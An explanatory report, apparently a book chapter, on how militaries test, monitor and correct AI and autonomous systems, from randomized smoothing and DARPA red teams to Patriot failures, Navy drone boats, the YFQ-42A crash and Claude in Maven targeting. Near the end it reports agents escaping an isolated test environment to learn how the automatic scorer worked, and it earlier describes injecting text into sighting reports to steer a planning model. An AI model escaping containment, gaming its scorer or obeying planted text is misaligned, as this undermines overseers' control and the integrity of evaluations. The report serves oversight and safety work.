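*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives a proof that this label can't change if the alteration to the original image is small enough. With two possible labels, "vessel" and "open water", the limit is:

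R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that a normally distributed value stays below with probability p. If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99:

R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58

The formula treats each possible image as a point in space, with a boundary between the points that the network labels "vessel" and those it labels "open water". Noise scatters the copies around the original point, and 99% of them land on the vessel side. A flat boundary would let an attacker flip the majority with the smallest change. For exactly 1% of the copies to land beyond a flat boundary, it must be 2.33 standard deviations from the original point. An attacker who moves the image less than that leaves most of the copies on the vessel side.

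Nobody can measure p exactly, so the system has to estimate it. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/n rule supports a p of at least 0.997, which gives a radius of about 0.69. If a million copies all got the same label, the radius would rise only to about 1.13. If each run takes a hundredth of a second and the boat's computer processes the copies one at a time, even 1,000 copies take 10 seconds, during which the boat travels 150 metres at full speed.

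More noise may not help either. Doubling σ to 0.5 enlarges the radius only if more than about 88% of the copies still get the same label, and heavy noise can easily hide a dinghy.

The radius is a distance between two images, calculated by squaring the change in each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. The examples below show how some changes to a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), compare with the limit of 0.58.

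| Change to the image | Distance | Covered by the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by one of 256 shades | 0.39 | Yes |
| One pixel goes from white to black | 1 | No |
| A cloud darkens every pixel by 0.1 | 10 | No |
| A sticker turns a 10 by 10 patch from white to black | 10 | No |

A small sticker can change an image by 17 times the radius of 0.58, and so can a passing cloud. The network may still label those images correctly, but the proof doesn't cover them. The radius is not a distance in metres, or the share of a hull that an enemy can repaint without changing the label. The proof also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the network has already mistaken a vessel for open water, smoothing can certify the wrong label.

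The method requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so it works on networks too large for the formal proofs described earlier. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions that cover differently shaped sets of changes, as well as several negative results. For the patrol boat, smoothing is most useful against slight tampering with the camera's data, but it offers little protection against paint.

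### GARD and SABER

DARPA launched the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019 to develop defences against broad categories of attack, because most existing defences worked only against particular attacks. The programme was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year, and DARPA gave some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

The public results listed on DARPA's *GARD* page include a testbed for defences, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, and a set of images of physical patches. These help researchers measure defences in the same way, which is useful when so many fail against a new attacker. The results fall well short of the guarantee in the programme's name. The 2026 agenda still lists poisoned data, adaptive attackers and credible benchmarks among the problems to solve.

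DARPA announced a successor of sorts, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in March 2025. It pays for a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack military systems that could enter service within one to three years. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations of such attacks have taken place in laboratories, where the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the AI. Dust and rain might spoil an attack that works in the laboratory, but an enemy in the field could combine it with jamming or a computer break-in.

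Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, set out a 24-month plan. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and another nine attacking a small drone. The final two months are for writing up the results. The exercises cover AI that interprets sensor data and leave out language models. The ground vehicle can have cameras, thermal sensors, radar, laser ranging and satellite positioning, while the drone relies mainly on a camera.

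The plan scores the red team's effectiveness as:

1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a common range, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 10 metres per second to 6, so P = 0.6, while T = 0.5 and C = 0.4. With equal weights, the score is 2. The goal for the last of the four experiments is a score 40% above the first, which here means 2.8. The team could reach it by cutting T to 0.27 and C to 0.20, even if the vehicle still travels at 6 metres per second. An attack that is quicker and cheaper to produce is more dangerous, so it makes sense to count time and cost, but DARPA should publish P, T and C separately.

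The public record so far is mostly plans and contracts. BAE Systems won $3.9 million of work in February 2026, according to *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. As of early December 2026, no exercise results appeared to be public. If the 24 months began with BAE's contract, the ground vehicle tests would run until about February 2027. Bastian's slides mark part of the work as classified, so outsiders may never learn which attacks worked.

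### Sensors, red teams and fixed limits

The most obvious protection is a second sensor that works differently. Paint that fools the patrol boat's camera doesn't remove the vessel's radar echo. But designers must decide what the boat does when the two sensors disagree. If it brakes when either one detects a vessel, an enemy must fool both to cause a collision, but can stop the boat with a single false echo. If it brakes only when both detect a vessel, a false echo alone won't stop it, but an enemy can cause a collision by hiding from just one sensor. Braking when either sensor detects a vessel seems right for avoiding collisions, but requiring both to agree would be safer for firing a weapon.

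An enemy also makes it riskier to estimate how often both sensors will fail by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose a painted pattern hides boats from the camera on 90% of approaches, and the radar misses 20% of small boats. If those failures were independent, both sensors would miss a small painted boat 18% of the time. But an enemy can pick a boat that the radar misses and paint it, which raises the figure to 90%. A red team therefore needs to attack both sensors together.

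Red teams are the best available test against an enemy, provided that they keep attacking the system after each fix. Replaying the old attack against the retrained KataGo would have suggested that the problem was solved, and only a newly trained attacker showed otherwise. A red team that finds nothing has shown only that its members couldn't break the system with the time, money and access they had, so its report should state all three. The team should also get a copy of the network, because an enemy who captures one boat will have the network too.

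Limits that don't depend on the attacked component are more reliable than trying to make the network impossible to fool. For example, a pattern on a hull can't raise a speed cap that runs on separate hardware. The boundary is less secure, because false satellite signals can mislead the boat about its position unless it also checks by radar.

Such limits reduce the damage a fooled patrol boat can do, but they don't help it detect ships. A smuggler in a painted boat can pass the patrol boat without causing it to break any of its limits. To detect the smuggler, the harbour needs another source of information, such as a shore radar, and someone to compare the radar's count of arrivals with the patrol boat's reports.

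## Finding and correcting failures over years of use

If the shore radar counts 40 vessels entering the harbour in one week and the patrol boat reports 38, somebody has to find out what happened to the other two.

Engineers correct failures in a cycle. They detect a failure, reproduce it, find its cause, correct it, retest the system and monitor it in service, where they may detect another. Suppose the radar log shows that the boat missed the same white ferry twice. The engineers play the boat's camera recordings through a copy of its network, and the copy misses the ferry too. They darken the images a little at a time and find that the network misses the ferry when low sun reflects off the white hull. They retrain the network on pictures of white hulls in low sun, test it and return the boat to service, where the radar operator keeps counting the vessels it misses.

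Without the recordings, the engineers would know only that two vessels were missing from a list. Reproducing a failure also makes the retest much shorter. If the boat misses a ferry on 1 patrol in 100, the engineers need 299 clean patrols to be 95% confident that the failure rate has fallen below 1%. If they can stage a sunset approach on which the old network misses the ferry half the time, five clean approaches are enough, because the old network would detect the ferry five times in a row only about 3% of the time.

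A correction can take weeks, so the crew needs an interim measure, such as keeping the boat in port for the hour before sunset.

### Faults in code and faults in trained networks

When an engineer changes a line of ordinary code, software tools can list the functions that depend on it, which are the most urgent to retest. A neural network can't be separated into parts this way, because nearly every output depends on a large share of its weights.

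A toy example shows the effect. Suppose the boat's software scores each object in view and reports a vessel if the score is at least 1:

score = w₁ × brightness + w₂ × sharpness of edges

With a brightness weight w₁ = 0.5 and a sharpness weight w₂ = 1, the white ferry in glare (brightness 1, sharpness 0.3) scores 0.8, so the boat misses it. Retraining raises w₁ to 0.8, which raises the ferry's score to 1.1. But it also raises the score of a lamp on the pier at midnight (brightness 1.2, sharpness 0.1) from 0.7 to 1.06, so the boat starts reporting the lamp as a vessel.

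An engineer testing white hulls at sunset has no obvious reason to check a lamp at midnight, but the scores for both depend on the same weight, w₁. A real network has millions of weights, and each retraining step adjusts most of them slightly to reduce the error on the current training pictures. If those pictures all show sunsets, nothing in the process preserves what the network learned about rain, and it can get worse at handling pictures taken in rain. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. They reduce it by mixing the old pictures in with the new ones, but this helps only in conditions that the old pictures cover.

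A retrained network can make fewer errors in total and still make new ones. Suppose the old network gets 100 of 10,000 stored images wrong and the new one gets 80 wrong. The retraining may have corrected 20 errors and added none, or corrected 60 and added 40. In the second case, the operator has learned to watch for white ferries but doesn't know about the 40 new errors, so the engineers should compare the two networks image by image.

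| Step | Fault in ordinary code | Fault in a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Repeat the inputs and the timing | Replay the recording, then vary it to see how far the failure extends |
| Find the cause | Trace it to a line or a number | Infer it from experiments, often as a gap in the training data |
| Correct | Change the line | Add examples and retrain, or leave the network alone and limit it from outside |
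| Retest | The functions that use the line, then the old tests | All the old tests, because any answer may have changed |

Limiting the network from outside is often safer than changing it. For example, the boat could report an "unknown vessel" whenever the camera software fails to label a radar echo. That would have caught the ferry without changing any of the network's weights, though it would also produce some false reports about buoys.

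### Reliability growth

If the cycle works, failures become less frequent. Engineers call this reliability growth, and often describe it with the Crow-AMSAA model, in which the expected number of failures after t hours of running is:

N(t) = λt^β

The number λ sets the scale and β sets the trend. If β is 1, the failure rate stays constant. If β is below 1, the system is improving, and above 1 it is getting worse.

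Suppose the patrol boat fails 10 times in its first 100 hours and β is 0.6. Then λ = 10/100^0.6 ≈ 0.63. The failure rate at any moment is the slope of N(t), and the mean time between failures is one divided by that slope:

mean time between failures = 1/(λβt^(β−1)) = t/(β × N(t))

| Hours of running | Failures so far | Mean time between failures at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 17 hours |
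| 1,000 | 40 | 42 hours |
| 10,000 | 158 | 105 hours |

Running the boat ten times as long makes it only about 2.5 times as reliable. At this pace, one boat would need about 2.8 million hours, or 318 years, to reach 1,000 hours between failures, and would fail about 4,600 times in that period. A fleet of 100 boats could reach the same level in just over three years if they pooled their failure reports and every boat received every correction.

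The model is useful for judging whether a test programme is on schedule, but its results are misleading when the count of failures is wrong. Suppose the crew logs every failure in the first 100 hours but only half of them after that. Between 100 and 1,000 hours the boat fails 30 times, but the crew logs 15, bringing the logged total to 25. Fitting the curve to the log gives a β of 0.4 and a mean time between failures of 100 hours, more than twice the true figure of 42.

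The curve also assumes that the boat's work stays the same and that each correction helps. Moving to a foggier port or retraining the network can cause a burst of new failures. The model counts a missed dinghy and a stuck log file as one failure each, so β can suggest that reliability is improving while the dangerous faults remain. Extending the curve far past the data is also open to Butler and Finelli's objection, described earlier.

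Total running hours can also hide a fault. A boat that runs for one hour a day for 100 days has the same total as a boat that runs for 100 hours without a break, but only the second will reveal a fault that grows with the time since the last restart.

### Patriot's clock

The US Army's Patriot air defence system had a fault of that kind. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains why the battery failed.

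When Patriot's radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where it should appear next and processes only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction uses the missile's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted in tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer had only 24 bits to hold it. The conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error was:

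3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

| Hours since restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Patriot's designers had expected it to move every few hours to avoid detection, and to face aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound. Both changes made the tracking error worse, because it grows with running time and target speed.

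The Army detected the fault two weeks before the Scud attack. On 11 February, its Patriot office received Israeli data that showed the range gate shifting by 20% after 8 hours. Officials assumed other users did not run their systems for that long, but they still corrected the software and released a new version on 16 February. It reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

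Restarting the computer would have set the clock back to zero, and it took only 60 to 90 seconds. On 21 February, the Patriot office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not say how long that was. The Israeli data showed a shift of 20% in 8 hours, or 2.5% an hour. Patriot stopped tracking Scuds at 50%, so the limit was about 20 hours. GAO found that nobody in the Army had used the data to work this out.

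The Israelis had the data because they attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but didn't use them, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. That fear was understandable in a war, but without its own recordings the Army relied on Israel to notice the fault.

GAO checked the Army's explanation of the tracking failure against the program code, so the cause is about as certain as the cause of such a failure can be. A corrected Patriot would have searched for the Scud in the right place, but it might still have missed. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear after long periods of operation.

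### The shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which identified eight contributing factors. Patriot's computer used a description of anti-radiation missiles that covered many types from around the world and was so broad that a descending Tornado matched it. The Tornado's IFF, the radio equipment that identifies an aircraft as friendly, did not reply to Patriot's signal, probably because it had lost power without triggering a cockpit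 warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler kind of IFF signal, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about other aircraft nearby.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. It also counted the rules of engagement, which the crew had followed, among the causes.

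Commanders then brought in an interim measure, which contributed to the second shooting. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led an assessment of the shootings, describes what happened in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Units kept the computer in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before a missile was launched. Later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. There was no missile to intercept, but the interceptor's own seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it.

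An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had followed their training. Blaming the operator can also end the search for causes too early. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines how software development contributes to military accidents. Its cases include the 2003 shootings and the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

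The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, carried out a wider review and blamed poor identification friend or foe (IFF), weak links between air defence systems, and Patriot's largely automatic operation. The IFF problem had already appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. Patriot did well at its main job, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. Two friendly aircraft were lost, about 1 in every 20,000 flights, and a test programme of a few hundred flights would almost certainly have missed a failure that rare.

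### What the Army corrected and what it left

The board's remedy was to give operators more control, but Hawley is less sure that they can use it. People are bad at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens, and the general who asked for the Army's assessment described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks an automated system is in effect fully automatic if its crew hasn't been trained to question it.

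Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews to leave the mode off. In 1991, crews needed it against Scuds, which came too fast for people to handle each step by hand. The mode seemed to work, and the Army came to rely on it despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about this reliance. A member of the Army's investigating team later said Hawley had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

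After the 2003 incidents, the Army added checks before a launch, included similar incidents in training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But according to Hawley, training in 2017 was not much longer than before, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when a test departed from its script.

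Software corrections also continued. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported that trials of one Patriot update, Post-Deployment Build 7, began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013 after a second regression test, in which testers check that a change has not broken something that used to work.

Hawley and the board agree that crews should be able to overrule the computer, and Hawley accepts that an attack by many missiles at once may leave no time to do so. A sensible compromise would require a person's approval when missiles are rare and friendly aircraft are common, and keep automatic firing for mass attacks. Crews would then need practice in recognising when to switch, and Hawley found this kind of training too short.

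### The Navy's drone boats

The two drone boat accidents off California in 2025, mentioned at the start, show how much the public account of a failure can vary. The first happened on 23 June in a marina, while support boats were towing drone boats out to sea. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy's early finding that an "inadvertent command" had turned on a drone boat's engine. The Navy would not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

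Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a fuller account. The drone's autonomy software was meant to stay off until the boats were well out to sea, but an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock, and the autonomy mode came on. The software had a rule to keep 80 metres from every other object, but the drone was on a tow line. The drone sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing its captain into the water. It then turned back towards the towboat for reasons that remain unclear. A second captain steered between them, and a third boat picked up the first captain, who was not seriously hurt.

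An 80-metre rule is sensible in open water, but a boat on a short tow line can't obey it. The patrol boat's 200-metre rule would have the same problem whenever somebody towed the boat home. The designers could add a "being towed" mode, but people would still have to set it correctly.

According to Manson, the corrections included giving drone boats a button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of the current mode. The button is a better correction than telling operators to be careful, because it still works when somebody sends the wrong message. Rival companies also agreed to share safety lessons.

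Much less is public about the second accident, the July collision with a stalled boat. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat hit a wave just before the impact and apparently continued on its course afterwards. It looked like a GARC, a BlackSea boat that can run autonomously or by remote control. The explanation from Reuters' source doesn't make clear whether the moving boat detected the one in front of it. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a reprint of the Reuters investigation, reports that the Pentagon has since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause can limit the damage but doesn't explain why the collision happened.

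In May, too, boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and idled while the Navy was launching 30 drone boats, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. The drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, so stopping is not always a safe response to bad input. Crews spent the night towing them in. The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely, but in a follow-up report sailors complained that company representatives had misguided the military. This matters because the Navy depends on the supplier, which usually knows the software best, for a frank account of the cause.

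### The YFQ-42A

The YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's two new drone wingmen, crashed shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company reviewed the accident with the Air Force and changed the software, and flights resumed by 21 May.

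In an interview for Trimble (2026), *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president, David Alexander, described the autopilot as a new type for fighter-like manoeuvres. It uses a method called inversion, which works backwards from the desired motion, using a model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that would produce it. If the model has the aircraft's balance wrong, the control movements will be wrong too.

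For example, suppose an aircraft weighs 40,000 newtons, and its weight acts 0.1 metres ahead of the point where the wings' lift acts. The tail must then cancel a nose-down turning effect of 40,000 × 0.1 = 4,000 newton-metres. If the weight really acts 0.2 metres ahead, the turning effect is 8,000 newton-metres, and the first command from an autopilot set for 0.1 metres cancels only half of it. Sensor feedback can correct the rest, but just after takeoff the aircraft has little height in which to do so. General Atomics has not said how large its error was.

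Alexander contrasted about 43 flights on the new autopilot with nearly 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours on the company's standard one. The old record offers little reassurance about the new autopilot, because the standard one flies long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard. If the crash is among the 43 flights, the new autopilot lost 1 aircraft in 43, or 2.3%. Allowing for that one loss, the 95% upper limit on the loss rate p is the solution of:

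(1 − p)⁴³ + 43p(1 − p)⁴² = 0.05

This gives a limit close to 11% per flight, which applies only to the version that crashed.

The Air Force presented the episode as a success for its approach. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that it was better to take risks in testing than in operations. That is fair for this crash, since finding the fault meant losing an uncrewed aircraft but no lives. Whether the programme as a whole is moving too fast depends on decisions about fielding.

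D'Urso (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* that the aircraft also fired a live missile over the China Lake range in California in November. Earlier flights with inert missiles had checked the aircraft's handling, its data link with the weapon and its response to operators' commands, according to Rogoway (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. Releasing a missile suddenly changes an aircraft's weight and can shift its balance, so this single shot also gave the corrected autopilot a limited test on the kind of calculation that had gone wrong in April.

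The autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot" software that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing for these drones (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, 2026). The autopilot handles the basics of flying, while the AI pilot chooses manoeuvres. The crash is therefore poor evidence of how well or badly the AI pilot works. It shows that an AI-based system can fail in its ordinary software, so a test programme that concentrates on the AI may miss such faults.

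### Keeping the lessons

None of the published causes of Patriot's clock error, the June boat accident and the YFQ-42A crash was a fault in a trained network. This doesn't show that trained networks are safer, because far fewer of them have been in service for long and their failures can be harder to notice. If a network mislabels one building in fifty, somebody has to check its answers to find the errors.

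The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), for example, used a model to find damaged buildings in aerial pictures after disasters. Officials noticed that it struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to do worse in regions that looked different from its training pictures. They told the supplier about these problems but kept no record of what they said, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). FEMA extended its use of the supplier for another year, so other staff could have relied on the model without knowing about either weakness. The agency had retired the project by February 2026.

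GAO examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including the Defense Department, and found that none of the four systematically collected lessons from buying AI. Officials said their policies didn't require it, and GAO read the policies and confirmed this. The sample is too small to show how often lessons are lost, but the lack of a requirement affects every purchase those agencies make. All four agreed to change their policies.

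Many of the lessons concern contracts, which can determine whether a correction is possible. The Pentagon's Maven programme began without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly. Officials later found that they couldn't hold suppliers to account for their weekly deliveries, and began to write performance measures into new contracts. Another FEMA project used an existing contract to save time, and then couldn't make its supplier test the system after the award. If the patrol boat's supplier owns the training pictures and the recordings, the navy may be unable to hire anyone else to retrain the network, so it should settle who owns them before it buys the boat.

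Outsiders also keep some records. The public AI Incident Database, for example, lists the June boat accident as *Incident 1561*. Such a list can include only failures that become public, so it leaves out most near misses and probably most mislabelled pictures.

A stored lesson also has to be specific enough for people who weren't involved to use. "Glare problem, now fixed" would be too vague to help a team at another harbour, just as the warning about "very long run times" was too vague to help the crew at Dhahran. A useful entry would give the sun's angle, the hull's colour, the network version and the share of ferries the network missed. It would also include the recordings, so that another team could run them through its own boat's software.

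## General-purpose models that advise commanders and analysts

The patrol boat's owners also have to decide where it goes each week. Suppose a staff officer gives a language model the tide tables, the ferry timetable and a month of sighting reports, and asks for patrols that cover the harbour approach without getting in the ferry's way. The model produces a two-page plan in half a minute. If the officer signs the plan unchanged, the model's output determines where the boat will be for the next seven days, even though the model has no connection to the rudder.

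### Why the earlier methods fit badly

The boat's designers could turn "keep your distance" into d ≥ 200 + v²/2, but nobody has a formula for whether the boat is getting in the ferry's way. An ordinary program can check parts of the plan, such as whether every waypoint lies inside the boundary and whether any leg requires more than 15 metres per second. A plan could pass those checks and still send the boat to an empty corner of the harbour every dawn, when the smugglers arrive elsewhere.

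Formal proofs need a stated set of inputs, but the assistant accepts any text. It is also hard to define a small change to a text. Randomised smoothing relies on the distance between two images, but deleting "not" from "the ferry does not run on Sundays" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while rewording a whole sighting report should change nothing. Some of the text also comes from strangers. If the sighting reports include radio messages from passing skippers, a skipper can add a sentence meant to steer the model, which receives both its instructions and its evidence as text.

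Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the Pentagon's habit of testing a system once and then using it indefinitely suited narrow AI, but not models that do many tasks and change constantly. However, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which ruled on a dispute between the Pentagon and Claude's maker, Anthropic, records that an installed Claude model can't change on its own and that updating it means training a new one. A navy can therefore test the exact version it uses, but each new version starts with no test record, as the boat's retrained network did.

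Advice also has no backup controller. When the boat's network steers badly, the error shows within seconds and a monitor can brake, but if a plan leaves the approach unwatched on Tuesday night and a ship slips in, there may be nothing to show that the plan was bad. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, covers a House proposal to extend the rules on autonomous weapons to planning aids. In it, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, raises a related problem. Conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. A model may take the same factors into account, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to find out how it reached its answer.

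### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

The US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the first time the US military had used generative AI at scale to select targets and plan strikes, according to The Decoder. The model was Anthropic's Claude. The day before the campaign began, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months.

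Claude was the language model inside the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. CSIS reports that by 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding the platform data from 179 sources. Once the computer-vision models mark a possible target, a user can compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. An unnamed official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase, but nobody has published the measurements behind those numbers.

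The campaign's size is better documented. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) gives a consistent figure of 300 to 500 targets a day for the period after the first three weeks. The pace was much faster at the opening, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

It is less clear how much of this Claude did. Kane and Chaudhry write that commanders used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, describes a system that suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. CSIS credits the whole platform with helping to strike the targets. These accounts are consistent with Claude mainly sorting targets while computer-vision models and existing target lists supplied most of the locations, but also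 with Claude having a larger role. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the Pentagon reportedly also used AI to evaluate whether strikes were legal.

Breaking Defense also reports that Pentagon users went through 20 billion tokens a day. A token is a word or a piece of one. If Maven's estimated 80,000 users accounted for all of it, each would have used 250,000 tokens a day, more than anyone can read carefully in a shift. Software must have fed much of this text to the models, so no person can have checked everything the models processed.

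None of these figures shows how often the advice was right, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance. On the first day of the campaign, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't establish whether a model's advice contributed. Any of an old map, a mislabelled building or a hurried approval could lead to the same strike, and investigators would need detailed records to tell them apart.

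By September, every US combatant command used the platform for intelligence and operations, and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

### Bounds on a planning assistant

Engineers can still put bounds around such a model, even though they can't prove much about it.

| Bound | On the harbour planning assistant | What it can miss |
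|---|---|---|
| Restricted data and tools | It reads charts and reports but can't send orders | A bad plan that a person sends |
| Logged actions | Software stores every request, answer and edit | Harm done before anyone reads the log |
| Human approval | An officer signs each plan | Errors that the officer doesn't notice |
| Task-specific evaluation | Testers set it 300 old planning problems | Requests unlike the 300 |
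| Retesting at each model change | The new version takes the same test first | New errors outside the test |

Restricted tools help most when they turn an assistant's words into numbers that an ordinary program can check. An assistant that plans a boat's route could be made to fill in a form with a position, time and speed for each leg, and a program could reject any plan that exceeds the boat's limits. In targeting, a program could compare every proposed coordinate with a list of protected sites. This would catch a school listed at the correct location but miss one too new to be on the list. Restrictions on access can also fail, as they did with Kimi K3. OpenAI agents left an isolated test environment in July 2026, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic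 scorer worked.

According to the California ruling, Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but the score can't block anything and Anthropic can't see it. The Pentagon therefore has to read the logs. A good log would also record what the officer did with the answer. If officers signed 97 of the last 100 patrol plans without changes, a supervisor should find out whether the plans were excellent or nobody was checking them.

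Errors are harder to reproduce than with the boat's camera, because a language model's output is usually partly random. If a request produces a wrong coordinate in 1 run out of 20, an investigator who repeats it once will probably get a correct answer, and would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error. The log should therefore include the original answer, the model version, the settings and every document the model received.

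The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it. They use prompts that mimic real work and compare the model's answers with baselines and with people's responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations. Testing on realistic work is the right approach, because a model's score on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, and invented details about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. Newer models have replaced those, so the scores are out of date, but their wide range is a good reason to test each task separately.

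Two results from 2026, both described earlier, show how hard it is to apply a published score to staff work. The refusal rates that FitzGerald and colleagues measured matter to a planner in a hurry, but a model that answers everything can still answer wrongly. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on Moonshot's hacking tasks allowed up to three attempts at each. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 43% per attempt would be enough:

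1 − (1 − 0.43)³ ≈ 0.81

An evaluation is useful only if it gives the model as many attempts at a task as staff will give it in practice. If an officer will ask for one plan and sign it, the evaluation has to score the model on a single attempt.

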